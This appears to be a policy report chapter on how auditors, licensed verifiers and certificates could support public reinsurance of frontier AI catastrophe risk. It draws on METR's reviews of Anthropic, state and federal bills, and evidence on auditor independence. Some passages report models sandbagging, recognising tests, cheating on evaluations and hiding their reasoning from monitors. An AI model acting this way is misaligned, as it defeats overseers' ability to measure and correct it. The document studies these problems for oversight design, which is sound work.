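A developer's accident record is too short to show how unlikely a catastrophe is. The $300 billion company had a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of causing a $100 billion loss. It would need about 3,000 accident-free years to show that the chance was no higher than that. Twelve developers with identical risks could pool their records and show it in 250 years, but they would be using completely different models long before then. The estimate has to come from reasoning about how a disaster could unfold, with test results and near misses as evidence for each step.

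### Models that behave differently in tests

A test is informative only if the model behaves as it would in ordinary use. UK AISI found that models can sandbag, or deliberately do badly on a test, when instructed to. It had no evidence at the time that models did so on their own, according to *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?*, a January 2026 summary by the law firm CMS.

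Anthropic's August 2026 assessment lists among its limitations that the company's models may be better at hiding abilities, and may recognise tests more often, than it believes. If a model does recognise tests and behaves better in them, more trials don't show how it behaves elsewhere. Even three million clean results would only give a very precise measure of its behaviour in tests.

UK AISI has also caught models cheating on its evaluations. It treats its count of cases as a minimum because the detection software can miss some. A model that cheats on a capability test may score above its true ability, so an insurer could overestimate the danger as well as underestimate it.

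Auditors who distrust tests can examine what models do in real use, but that is getting harder too. *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, 2026), a UK AISI report published in May and based partly on interviews with 25 experts, describes how AI systems may become harder to audit, monitor and investigate. The institute reported in December, in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, that this is already happening. Frontier models solve more hard problems without writing out their reasoning, and have more control over the reasoning they do write out. The institute doesn't think other methods can fully replace written reasoning yet.

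This weakens an audit that depends on transcripts. An auditor could once read why a model took a suspicious step, but with a newer model may see the step and have to guess the reason.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR's 2026 reviews of several Anthropic risk reports are the best evidence of what an outside reviewer can achieve. METR largely agreed with the company that the risks were low, but often for different reasons.

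In March METR reviewed two versions of Anthropic's report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage people's work. Anthropic shared the full text, including the passages it would withhold from the public. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR judged the evidence in the later version generally clear, but said more analysis would help in some places.

In May METR was more critical of another Anthropic report, which argued that models automating research posed very little risk of a catastrophe. METR (2026) agreed with the conclusion but found the evidence for it inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the model. METR objected to the survey's small sample, framing and coarse answer options, and noticed that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have disagreed with the company on the report's evidence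 alone. It agreed because of its own tests of the model, and because nobody had publicly reported that the model had automated a major field of research.

An auditor who assessed only the developer's paperwork would have failed this report, while one who could use outside evidence would have passed the model. A public scheme should give more weight to the model, but it would still need the company to fix the paperwork, because outside evidence may not be available next time.

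In October three METR researchers assessed Anthropic's claim that the risk from its misaligned models was low (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). They worked only from the internal version of Anthropic's August report. Anthropic could have blocked or redacted their review but did neither. Their best guess was that the claim was right, but mainly because Anthropic's models weren't yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave much less credit to the company's safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

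They also weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Some of the examples left out of the public version made them think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. The reason for the low risk matters as much to a reinsurer as the rating, because effective monitoring may keep a developer safe when its next model is more capable, but the limits of its current model give no such assurance.

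The November review had by far the deepest access of the four. METR spent eleven weeks on it with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). It interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. Anthropic gave METR free use of its models but didn't pay it. The review looks like an AAL-2 audit in length and access, but METR examined only the speed of research, not the company's security.

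METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though it wouldn't have been surprised by a speedup of 1.3 or 3 times. Its main measurement combined many benchmarks and gave 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave results from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed, with great uncertainty, that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration.

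In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research.

The public can check very little of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could speed up other AI developers. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk and to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions. METR also noted that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were uncertain about them.

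*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of Anthropic's report. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI had made its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just under two, and it thought the true figure could plausibly be higher than two. METR used numbers in the private version to calculate a speed-up of 1.97 on one indicator. The public sentence was defensible, but it sounded much more certain than the private version.

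If a backstop refused cover to any developer whose research had doubled in speed, this evidence couldn't settle the case. METR had eleven weeks, internal data and a cooperative company, and its range still included values both above and below a doubling. The backstop would have to decide beforehand whether to cover an applicant when the evidence is inconclusive.

Redaction is easier to solve. Anthropic worries that publishing the evidence would help its rivals, but it could still show the evidence to officials who are bound to secrecy. A scheme could make full disclosure to those officials a condition of cover. It would need staff who could understand the evidence, or it would have to rely on the auditor's summary, as the public does.

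### Criteria that an audit can support today

Audits are good at confirming what a company did but poor at confirming that nothing terrible will happen, so some eligibility criteria are workable now.

| Criterion | Can an audit support it in December 2026? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The developer followed its framework for a given release | Yes, at AAL-2 | The auditor sees a sample of decisions |
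| Required controls, such as monitoring and limits on copying weights, are in use | Mostly | The company may leave systems off the list |
| The model's safeguards withstand an attack of a stated cost | Yes, for the methods tried | Attackers may invent a better method or spend more |
| The model lacks a particular dangerous ability | Partly | A test can prove that the ability exists, but not that it is absent |
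| The model isn't misaligned | No | It may behave differently when tested |
| The chance of a catastrophe is below a set figure | No | Nobody has the data or a tested method |

An auditor can learn much more from a clean test of a company's controls than from a clean test of its models. Suppose a scheme requires monitoring on every run in which a model uses software tools, which OpenAI lacked before the Hugging Face break-in. An auditor picks 300 runs at random from the company's records. If all 300 had monitoring, the auditor can be 95% confident that no more than about 1% of the listed runs lacked it. These runs have already happened, so the audit can't change whether they were monitored, whereas a model may behave differently when it is being tested.

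The remaining problem is that the list an auditor samples from may be incomplete. An auditor sampling from the 141,000 transcripts that Anthropic first searched could not have found the fourth incident, because it wasn't among them. An auditor can compare the list with records of computing use, but Brundage and colleagues think that at AAL-2 a company could still hide whole training runs. An AAL-2 audit therefore catches careless developers much more reliably than dishonest ones. The signed declaration partly makes up for this, because a chief executive who signs a false one can be prosecuted.

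The case for safety conditions rests on two assumptions, that some practices reduce the risk of catastrophe and that outsiders can verify those practices. The second is easier to satisfy, at least for controls that leave records. Outsiders can largely verify these controls when a developer cooperates, but it will stay doubtful whether they can do so when a developer is trying to deceive them until something like AAL-3 becomes practical.

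Whether the practices help is partly a matter of judgement. The evidence is strongest for controls that block a known route to disaster, such as the containment, monitoring and weight security that Weil points to. Nobody has measured how much these controls reduce the chance of a $100 billion loss, but fire insurers also had reasons to want sprinklers before they could price their effect exactly. The case for alignment training is weaker, because companies judge it largely by tests that the training itself may have taught models to pass.

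Cotra (2026), who works inside the profession at METR, goes further in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* and thinks that talk of verifying and auditing has run ahead of the science. She points out that there is no settled way to measure whether a model might try to escape human control, and that companies' claims about this are too vague to confirm or refute. She would have outside investigators focus on producing new evidence and publishing as much of it as possible, so that other scientists could judge their work and companies could copy what works for their rivals.

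Her objection is convincing for loss of control but applies less to weight security or monitoring, where an auditor can state exactly what to look for. It also suggests that a backstop could set a condition that doesn't depend on the missing science, by requiring developers to admit investigators, give them records and staff time, and let them publish what they find. METR's report on the Hugging Face break-in shows roughly what to expect. It explained its methods and evidence in detail but left out the prompts and code behind its analysis. An official can easily tell whether a developer has granted that access, but only someone who has read the unredacted version can judge whether the developer removed more than it needed to.

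## Certification and licensed verifiers

Readers of an audit must decide for themselves what its findings mean. In its October review, METR judged that the risk from Anthropic's models was probably low but that the company's evidence for this was poor, so an official would still have had to decide whether to grant public cover. With certification, a recognised body decides beforehand whether the developer has reached a fixed pass mark. The decision holds for a set period, and a law or contract attaches a consequence to it, such as access to insurance or an easier defence in court.

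A certificate suits a public insurer, whose staff would only have to check a name and an expiry date. But it omits the auditor's caveats. If the auditor saw no sign of a dangerous ability in the systems it sampled, the certificate records only a pass.

### How a licensed verifier works

In most proposals for AI, an independent verification organisation would issue the certificate. Weil traces the idea to Gillian Hadfield, who developed it as "regulatory markets", in which governments license private regulators and AI developers must pay for their oversight. Dean Ball, who compares the arrangement to bank supervision, argued for a version that the nonprofit Fathom turned into model legislation. Supporters of the idea think that officials understand frontier AI less well than the laboratories do, and that written rules go out of date. They expect private verifiers to know the technology better,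 and competition to push them to keep their methods current.

The Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 628*, which has not become law, sets out the steps in detail. Suppose a new firm wants to verify that hospital chatbots don't recommend dangerous doses of drugs.

1. The firm sends the state attorney general a plan. It names the risk, proposes a definition of acceptable mitigation, and picks something measurable to stand for it. That might be the number of dangerous answers per 10,000 test questions, with a baseline of 20 and a target of two.
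2. The attorney general may license the firm after finding that it is independent of the AI industry and that every part of the plan is adequate. The licence names the risk and the market segment, so this firm could verify dosing advice in hospital chatbots and nothing else.
3. A chatbot's developer may apply for verification, but doesn't have to. The firm tests the chatbot, sets conditions and keeps monitoring it. It must withdraw the verification if the developer stops cooperating, ignores a required correction or breaks its own AI policies.
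4. A patient receives a dangerous dose and sues. If the chatbot was verified at the time of the injury, the court starts from a presumption that the developer isn't liable. The patient needs clear and convincing evidence, a stricter standard than the usual "more likely than not", that the developer did something on a fixed list, such as acting recklessly or misleading the verifier, and that this caused the injury.

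In Hadfield's model, the state chooses the safety outcome and verifiers compete to check whether it is met. Fathom likewise describes Connecticut's new pilot as assessing whether products meet standards set by the state. But in Connecticut and Ohio the applicant proposes the acceptable level of risk and the state only approves it, so two verifiers could be licensed for the same risk with different pass marks. A backstop that accepted either certificate would in effect apply the lower standard.

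The state also needs its own expertise to judge whether each plan is adequate. The June 2026 draft of the federal bill would have given this job to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a Commerce Department office. It would have raised the office's budget from $15 million to $100 million a year, according to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026).

Verifiers can count dosing errors because they are common, but $100 billion accidents are too rare for that. A verifier of extreme risks would have to measure something else, such as the resources an attacker needs to defeat the safeguards or the share of internal test runs that the developer monitors. Those are worth measuring, but the main attraction of licensed verifiers is that they judge results and leave the methods to the developer. For the losses a backstop covers, there are no results to judge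 until it is too late to prevent the loss.

### Connecticut, Ohio, California and Congress

The four versions differ most in what they give a developer that passes.

| | Connecticut, Public Act 26-100 | Ohio, House Bill 628 | California, SB 813 | FRONTIER Act, July 2026 text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Enacted as a pilot, October 2027 to March 2031 | In a House committee in May 2026 | Failed in 2026 | Introduced, not passed |
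| Must developers take part? | No | No | No | Yes, the very largest |
| What the verifier examines | An AI model | An AI model or application | Whether the developer meets an accredited private body's standards | The developer's framework, governance, monitoring and safeguards |
| What the developer gains in court | It may show the finding as evidence | A presumption that it isn't liable | A shield from tort liability | Nothing |

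Connecticut takes the most cautious approach. Under the Connecticut General Assembly's *Public Act No. 26-100* (2026), a developer can use a verifier's finding only in private lawsuits over personal injury or property damage, and only for harms within the verifier's approved scope. It cannot use the finding in cases brought by the state attorney general. A developer that acted recklessly, misled the verifier or ignored a required correction loses the benefit.

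The Department of Consumer Protection may approve at most five verifiers for the pilot, which it must run "within available appropriations". Each verifier must have procedures for reassessing a model after a material change, including a change in its training data or intended use. According to the Connecticut Office of Legislative Research's *OLR Bill Analysis* (2026), legislators moved the pilot from an earlier AI bill into an act that also covers cannabis and event tickets. The department must evaluate the pilot by the end of 2028, fifteen months after it begins. By then the department may know whether developers signed up, but it is unlikely to know whether verified models cause fewer serious accidents.

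Ohio's bill had two committee hearings in March 2026, and Fathom testified in favour at the second, according to the Ohio House of Representatives' *House Bill 628*. Fathom was also behind California's failed bill. Weil expects similar proposals to return, and Virginia has told a state commission to study the model.

The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, grew out of a broader draft called the Great American AI Act, as Baeza Garcia (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan, the June draft would have required every developer with more than $500 million in revenue to hire a licensed verifier, which would audit compliance and judge whether the company's safety framework was good enough. The July bill splits the two jobs. Only developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years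 would need a licensed verifier as well as an ordinary auditor.

That verifier's work looks more like continuous supervision than certification. Under the July text of the bill, it reports simultaneously to the Commerce Department and the developer at least every six months, and its remit includes the developer's internal use of its models. It must report within seven days if it concludes that an earlier favourable finding no longer holds. If it sees an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter within 72 hours to the Secretary of Commerce, who can suspend the model. King, a researcher at the Foundation for American Innovation, considers the bill the most promising proposal to date, partly because it keeps detailed technical standards out of the statute.

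Neither federal version uses verification to protect the developer from lawsuits, and Trahan's office stressed that the June draft preserved product liability claims. The July bill does protect the verifier. If a model it assessed causes a catastrophe, people can sue the verifier only for death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct, which again must be proved by clear and convincing evidence. Without some limit on liability, few firms would take the work, since one claim could exceed everything they had ever earned. But a careless verifier that missed the cause of a $100 billion accident would owe the victims nothing, and its main penalty would be losing its licence.

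Fathom treats that penalty as central to the design, because the government can remove a verifier whose work proves inadequate. The rules for revocation vary. Ohio's attorney general must revoke the licence if a verified model causes a material harm of the kind the verifier was meant to prevent, though the verifier may get a chance to fix the problem. Connecticut's commissioner may revoke it if the harm reveals a material deficiency in the verifier's methods. The FRONTIER Act excuses a verifier that had reported the weakness and recommended an adequate fix that the developer failed to make.

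Suppose an Ohio verifier has 50 chatbots on its books, each with an independent 1% chance a year of causing a material harm. Its chance of facing revocation within a year is

1 − 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 40%

even if it does good work. Now suppose it has verified 12 frontier models, each with a 1-in-1,000 chance a year of causing a catastrophe. Its chance of facing revocation over one of them is about 1.2%. The threat is harsh where harms are ordinary and almost absent where a public reinsurer most needs it.

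Ohio's verifiers can also change their tests as soon as they notify the attorney general, who then has six months to object. That lets them keep up with the technology, but it would also let a verifier lower its pass mark and issue certificates on the new terms for months. A backstop that relied on such certificates could let stricter tests take effect immediately and hold weaker ones until officials approve them.

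### ISO/IEC 42001 and AIUC-1

Private certificates already exist. One of the two best known is for ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for AI management systems that the international standards bodies ISO and IEC published in December 2023. It sets requirements for the policies, responsibilities, risk assessments and internal reviews through which an organisation handles AI. A certification body examines these arrangements, issues a certificate that normally lasts three years, and returns each year for a lighter check. Anthropic announced in January 2025 that it had obtained this certificate.

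The organisation chooses which parts of its business the certificate covers and which of the standard's listed controls apply to it, giving reasons for its choice of controls. The standard sets no limit on what a model can do, so a company could follow a well-documented process and still release a dangerous model. For a public reinsurer, the certificate is similar to a finding that a developer has a framework and follows it, since neither shows that the developer's models are safe.

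AIUC-1, the standard behind the insurance that AIUC sells, applies to a product. Its requirements for AI agents cover data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and harm to society. Outside evaluators run technical tests on the agent every quarter. Because AIUC insures the certified companies, claims will gradually show whether certified agents cause fewer insured losses. ISO/IEC 42001 doesn't produce this feedback.

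Connecticut's and Ohio's verifiers would also certify products. Of the schemes compared here, only the FRONTIER Act requires a verifier to look at how the whole company handles catastrophic risk.

The difference matters because an agent is a model plus instructions, filters and a limited set of tools. An airline's booking agent, for example, might be built on a frontier model and able to look up flights and issue refunds. If an evaluator can't make it leak passengers' data, invent a refund policy or help with a crime, that is good evidence about the booking agent. But other customers may give the same model a code editor and access to live servers. The developer may run it internally with the safeguards off, as OpenAI did before the Hugging Face break-in, or a thief may copy its weights without the airline's filters. AIUC-1's section on harm to society doesn't close this gap, because it too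 covers what the agent can be made to do.

If 1,000 certified agents run on one model, their certificates aren't 1,000 independent pieces of evidence, because a hidden fault in the model could affect them all. Certifying agents is useful for the lowest layer of cover, where losses are frequent and independent. The public layer needs evidence about the developer and its model, which the airline can't supply.

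### The SAFETY Act of 2002

The nearest public precedent for a safety approval with legal effects is the SAFETY Act, part of the Homeland Security Act of 2002. After September 11, companies that made bomb detectors or supplied security guards feared that lawsuits would ruin them if an attacker got past their detectors or guards. Congress responded with the Act, which protects sellers of approved anti-terrorism products and services from such suits.

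A company applies to the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), which can grant two main levels of approval. "Designation" limits the seller's liability to the amount of insurance DHS requires it to carry, and rules out punitive damages. DHS can't require more insurance than the market offers on reasonable terms. "Certification" adds a presumption that the seller has a complete defence, which victims can overcome only by showing fraud or wilful misconduct in what the seller told DHS.

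DHS reviewers consider how strong the evidence is that the product works, whether it is ready to use, how large the seller's liability could be, and how much danger the public would face without it. They also consider whether the seller would probably keep the product off the market without liability protection. For certification, they must also find that the product performs as intended, meets the seller's specifications and is safe to use.

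An approval lasts five to eight years and can lapse earlier if the seller significantly changes the product. That period is sensible for a metal detector, but ChatGPT had existed for only four years in December 2026, and a frontier developer significantly changes its product several times a year.

DHS has approved hundreds of products and services, including screening equipment, guard services and security programmes at sports stadiums. The protection applies only after the Secretary of Homeland Security determines that an attack was an act of terrorism, and no Secretary is known to have done so for an approved product. The protection came closest to being tested after the 2017 mass shooting at a Las Vegas concert. MGM Resorts, which owned the venue, had used a security contractor with DHS certification, and in 2018 it asked federal courts to rule that the Act barred the victims' claims.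 MGM settled with the victims for about $800 million before any court had decided the question. The Act's history therefore shows that a government can run such an approval process for two decades and that companies will apply, but it gives no evidence about what happens to victims when the protection is used.

CSIS's proposals for AI include a federal qualification framework in the style of the SAFETY Act and a backstop modelled on the terrorism programme. The SAFETY Act analogy works for some products, such as an AI system that finds security flaws in hospital software before attackers do, but it is weak for a frontier model. The seller of a bomb detector reduces a danger someone else created, and the Act's liability relief encourages it to sell more detectors. A frontier developer's product may itself be the danger, so the same relief would encourage the developer to sell more of what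 the public is insuring against.

### A lawsuit certificate as a ticket to public cover

If states will license verifiers anyway, there is a decent case for a public reinsurance program to accept those verifiers' certificates. Developers would avoid a second inspection, and the government would avoid a second bureaucracy. Eligibility for reinsurance would also give developers another reason to pass the verifiers' inspection.

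However, a certificate designed for lawsuits covers less than a public reinsurer needs. A court needs to know whether the developer managed one kind of risk, in one product, at the time somebody was hurt, while the reinsurer needs to know whether anything the company does could cause a loss above $20 billion. Under the Ohio bill, a developer could hold a valid certificate for its hospital chatbot and none for how it stores its most dangerous model. The reinsurer would have to specify which risks a certificate must cover, and there may be no verifier licensed to assess them.

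Revoking a verifier's licence could also leave other developers without cover. Suppose three frontier developers use the same verifier and one of them causes a catastrophe. Ohio's bill would normally require the state to revoke the verifier's licence. If cover depends on a current certificate from a licensed body, the other two developers could lose their cover in the same week, when insurers are most likely to be pulling back. The scheme would need to give them time to find a new verifier.

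The most serious problem is that a developer could get both a weaker duty to pay its victims and a public guarantee. Take the earlier example of a company worth $300 billion with a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of causing a $100 billion loss, or $100 million a year on average. The industry's layers, including the developer's own share, pay the first $20 billion and the state pays the other $80 billion, but only if a court holds the developer liable. Suppose the chance of liability is 80% in an ordinary case and 20% if a certificate creates a presumption like Ohio's. Both percentages are invented for illustration.

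| Who bears the average yearly loss | No presumption | With the presumption |
|---|---|---|
| The developer, its insurers and the industry pool | $16 million | $4 million |
| The state, through the backstop | $64 million | $16 million |
| Victims who receive nothing | $20 million | $80 million |

Taxpayers gain $48 million a year only if the state leaves uncompensated victims without help, and the argument for a backstop began with the claim that a government can't do that. If the state compensates those victims as well, its average cost is $84 million a year without the presumption and $96 million with it. The extra $12 million equals what the industry saves, so the presumption moves the industry's share of the loss to the public.

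With the presumption, four times as much of each loss goes unpaid, so the chance of a catastrophe would have to fall by three-quarters, to 1 in 4,000, just to leave victims no worse off on average. Supporters could argue that certified developers are safer, so there will be fewer victims. That may be true, but no auditor can currently show a reduction that large.

The presumption also cuts the value of public cover to this company from $64 million to $16 million a year, so the company would no longer spend $50 million a year to qualify for the cover alone. It might still spend that much for the shield, but then the victims would be paying for the incentive.

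If a cap like the SAFETY Act's limited a developer's liability to the $500 million of private insurance it had to carry, courts couldn't order it to pay more, and the pool and the state would have nothing to cover. A law that applied both of CSIS's ideas, the cap and the backstop, to the same accidents would need to let the backstop pay victims directly, regardless of how much the developer owed.

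Price-Anderson, which limits reactor owners' liability but removes most of their legal defences after a severe accident, suggests a simpler solution. A developer could likewise use its certificate in ordinary lawsuits but agree, as a condition of public cover, not to rely on it in lawsuits over any accident large enough to reach the industry pool. Connecticut's rule would need the least adjustment, because a finding there is only evidence that a court may weigh. Under Ohio's bill, the waiver would have to remove the presumption for the largest accidents, and a developer that valued that protection more than the cover would refuse the cover unless the law required it.

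## Who selects and pays the auditors

In the main proposals for verifying AI developers, the government licenses verifiers, but each developer chooses its own and pays the fees. A public reinsurer that relied on the verifier's findings would be trusting a firm whose next contract depends on the developer it assessed.

### Four separate decisions

Any audit scheme has to settle who may work as an auditor, who picks the auditor for each audit, who pays, and who reads the full report. A scheme can settle one of these well and another badly, though people often treat them all as the single question of whether the auditor is independent. If a central fund pays every auditor the same fee but developers still choose, a developer can look for the most lenient firm. If a regulator assigns the auditor but the developer negotiates the fee, the developer can pay too little for a thorough audit. If only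 the developer sees the full report, it can hide a bad one.

Four real or proposed arrangements differ in who selects and pays the auditors. The last two rows concern pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, which Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues studied in an experiment reported in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

| | Who licenses the auditor? | Who chooses it? | Who pays? | Who sees the full report? |
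|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 text | The Commerce Department | The developer | The developer | The department and the developer |
| METR's November 2026 review of Anthropic | Nobody | METR and Anthropic, by agreement | Not Anthropic | METR and Anthropic |
| Gujarat's ordinary audits | The state regulator | The factory | The factory | The regulator and the factory |
| Gujarat's experimental audits | The state regulator | The researchers, at random | A central fund | The regulator and the factory |

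The federal bill lets each of the largest developers retain a licensed verifier "of its choice", as King puts it, but its rules for the verifier's report are much stricter. Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), the verifier must describe any limits on its access. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a redacted copy and explain what it removed and why. If federal or state lawyers think the developer removed too much, the department can read the original and decide whether it did.

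Brundage and colleagues report that today's voluntary assessments mostly take place under confidential contracts that developers and evaluators negotiate case by case, and that some developers don't name their evaluators. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether a developer dismissed a stricter firm before hiring the one it quotes. A reinsurance scheme could require auditors to tell it whenever a developer hires or dismisses them.

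Brundage and colleagues would give the full report to the company's board, the relevant executives and in some cases regulators, while the public gets a summary that the auditor confirms is fair. Under a backstop, the insurer in the bottom layer would also need the details to set its price. The other developers in the industry pool would want to see the report too, because they would help pay for an accident, but it would contain a competitor's secrets. They could reasonably get the auditor's conclusions without the evidence.

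### Weil and Allen on verifiers that developers choose

Weil expects verifiers chosen by developers to become lenient, because they depend on repeat business from the companies they clear and a developer that shops around will find a lenient one. He thinks competition among licensed verifiers will make them laxer, though supporters of licensing expect it to make them better at their job. He says this happened with credit-rating agencies, which competed before the 2008 financial crisis for fees from the companies whose securities they graded. In his view, a legal shield makes the problem worse by giving developers reason to do only what earns the shield.

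The usual answer to lenient verifiers is that the state can revoke their licences. Weil replies that officials would need enough expertise to second-guess technical judgements, and the case for private verifiers began with the claim that officials lack that expertise.

Supporters also point to Underwriters Laboratories (UL), whose safety mark appears on billions of products even though manufacturers pay for the tests. UL began in 1894 with the backing of fire insurers, who lost money when buildings burned. Weil thinks the system still works now that manufacturers pay because the people a toaster might electrocute are mostly its buyers, who want a mark they can trust. Frontier AI is different because much of the danger falls on people who aren't customers.

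Gregory Allen answers in the CSIS paper that nobody supervised the rating agencies, whereas AI verifiers would hold a public licence. The Connecticut and Ohio texts bar a verifier's staff from holding shares in the companies they verify or working for them. Ohio's bill also cancels the legal benefit of any verification that a developer obtained through misrepresentation. Allen sees verification as an addition to the insurer's own scrutiny, because an insurer that relied on a verifier would still have its own money at risk.

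Fathom, which developed the verifier model and funded Allen's paper, welcomed the FRONTIER Act as a way to build a "competitive marketplace of independent verifiers". Parts of the reply are sound despite Fathom's interest.

The ban on shares and jobs is useful, but it deals with a different conflict from the one Weil describes. A verifier whose staff own no shares in a developer still wants that developer to hire it again next year. The public licence is a better answer because a verifier could lose its whole business over one dishonest report, but this only works if somebody is likely to discover the dishonesty. Allen accepts the general point when he criticises the Illinois audit law, under which the state doesn't license auditors or set standards for their independence. He fears that developers there will select their own reviewers and file the paperwork.

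### Credit ratings before and after issuers paid

Credit-rating agencies grade bonds by how likely the borrower is to repay. They used to sell their ratings to investors, then switched to charging the companies that issue the bonds. Moody's made the change in 1970 and Standard & Poor's (S&P) in 1974, so for about four years the two agencies graded the same bonds under different payment systems.

Jiang, Stanford and Xie used this gap in a 2012 paper in the *Journal of Financial Economics*. While S&P still charged investors, it rated the same bonds lower than Moody's did. After S&P began charging issuers, its ratings rose and the difference disappeared. They rose only for bonds with higher expected fees or weaker credit, where an agency would be most tempted to please the issuer.

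According to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress set up, Moody's gave its top grade to nearly 45,000 mortgage-related securities between 2000 and 2007. In 2006 it gave that grade to about 30 every working day, and 83% of the mortgage securities that received it that year were later downgraded. These figures don't measure how much of the failure came from who paid the agencies, because the agencies also used models that badly underestimated the effect of a national fall in house prices.

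Duflo and colleagues cite two studies that come closer. One found that, within a single agency, the team that monitored existing ratings was more accurate than the team that dealt with clients. The other compared the ratings that an issuer-paid agency and an investor-paid agency gave the same companies, and found larger differences where the issuer-paid agency had more business at stake.

Allen is roughly right that the agencies lacked supervision. From 1975 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial markets regulator, decided which agencies' ratings counted under its rules, but Congress didn't give it clear powers to inspect the agencies until 2006. The ratings are therefore good evidence that payment by issuers biases judgement, but they provide little evidence on whether licensing and supervision would have corrected the bias.

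### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Gujarat licensed and supervised its pollution auditors. Since 1996 the state has required factories with high pollution potential to hire an outside auditor, who visits three times a year, measures the pollution and reports to the factory and the regulator. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years and allowed each team at most 15 factories. An audit firm could audit the same factory for at most three years in a row, and could lose its certificate for filing false reports.

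Factories could often buy a report for less than the cost of taking the measurements, so some auditors presumably didn't take them.

Duflo and colleagues worked with the regulator to test a new four-part set of rules on 473 factories around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. They put about half the factories, chosen at random, under the new rules for 2009 and 2010 and left the rest under the existing system.

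1. The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to accept it.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees (about $900). Factories under the old system reported paying about 24,000 on average, which was too little to cover the required tests.
3. Engineering colleges made unannounced visits and repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
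4. In the second year, the fund paid the most accurate half of the auditors 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Under the old system, auditors' reports were often false. They put 93% of factories within the legal limit for soot and dust, but re-checks found only 41% there. They also placed 73% of factories just under the limit, in the top quarter of the permitted range, while re-checks found 19% in that range. Across all pollutants, about 29% of readings falsely showed a factory as compliant.

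The new rules cut that false reporting by about 80%, to roughly 5% of readings. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more pollution at the factories they had been randomly assigned to, so the terms of the job affected how honestly they reported.

About six months after the last audits, average pollution at the factories under the new rules was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the others. The reduction came from the dirtiest factories and was nearly all in water pollution. The share of readings within the legal limits barely changed.

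The regulator's enforcement explains this pattern. It seldom did much about small violations, but when a reading was more than ten times the limit, it threatened to close the factory or cut off its power more than 70% of the time. Accurate audits therefore gave mainly the worst polluters a reason to change. Likewise, honest audits alone would not make AI developers safer if the officials running a public backstop never refused cover.

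The experiment tested the four parts together, so it can't show how much each contributed. Reported pollution rose sharply when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests the bonus had its own effect. The study also ran for only two years, and Duflo and colleagues warn that over a longer period the re-checkers might collude with the auditors.

This is the best available test of Allen's reply, and it contradicts his main point. Licences, limits on repeat business and the threat of losing a certificate were all in place, and nearly three in ten readings were still false. However, the evidence supports a stronger version of his position, in which the state keeps private verifiers but assigns them and re-checks their work.

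### Why random assignment and re-checks work

An auditor who is tempted to soften a finding has to compare two amounts. Softening pays if

r × F > d × L

Here *F* is the value of the client's future fees, *r* is how much a harsh finding lowers the chance of earning them, *d* is the chance that somebody exposes the softened report, and *L* is the auditor's loss if that happens.

Suppose a developer's future business is worth $5 million to an auditor, and a harsh report would halve the chance of keeping it. Honesty would then cost the auditor $2.5 million in expected business. If losing its licence would cost the auditor $20 million, that threat outweighs the lost business only when the chance of exposure is above 12.5%. If only a catastrophe can expose the error, and the chance of one is 1 in 1,000 a year, the expected annual penalty is $20,000. A 20% chance of a reliable re-check would raise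 it to $4 million.

Random assignment changes the other side of the formula. If the scheme decides who gets which job, a harsh report doesn't affect the auditor's next assignment, so *r* falls to about zero. But the scheme has to control the auditor's whole relationship with the developer, because an auditor who also sells the developer consulting services, or hopes to work there, still has something to lose from a harsh report.

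### What doesn't carry over from Gujarat

Frontier AI has very few developers. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, an Institute for Security and Technology commentary on an OpenAI proposal, Khan (2026) counts roughly five frontier labs in the United States, and METR's comparison of safety frameworks covers 12 companies. Gujarat's regulator could choose among 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment and 34 in the second. If an AI scheme had only three qualified auditors, revoking one licence would remove a third of its capacity. Officials would hesitate to do this, and the auditors would know it, so *L* would be smaller than the written rules imply.

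A small market also makes it hard for an auditor to avoid depending on one client. In other professions, a client that provides more than 10% or 15% of an audit firm's yearly fees counts as a possible threat to the firm's independence. An auditor needs at least ten clients paying equal fees to stay within the 10% limit, or seven to stay within the 15% limit. With 12 developers, only one auditor could meet either limit from frontier work alone. Brundage and colleagues suggest a higher limit, or auditors that also have clients outside frontier AI.

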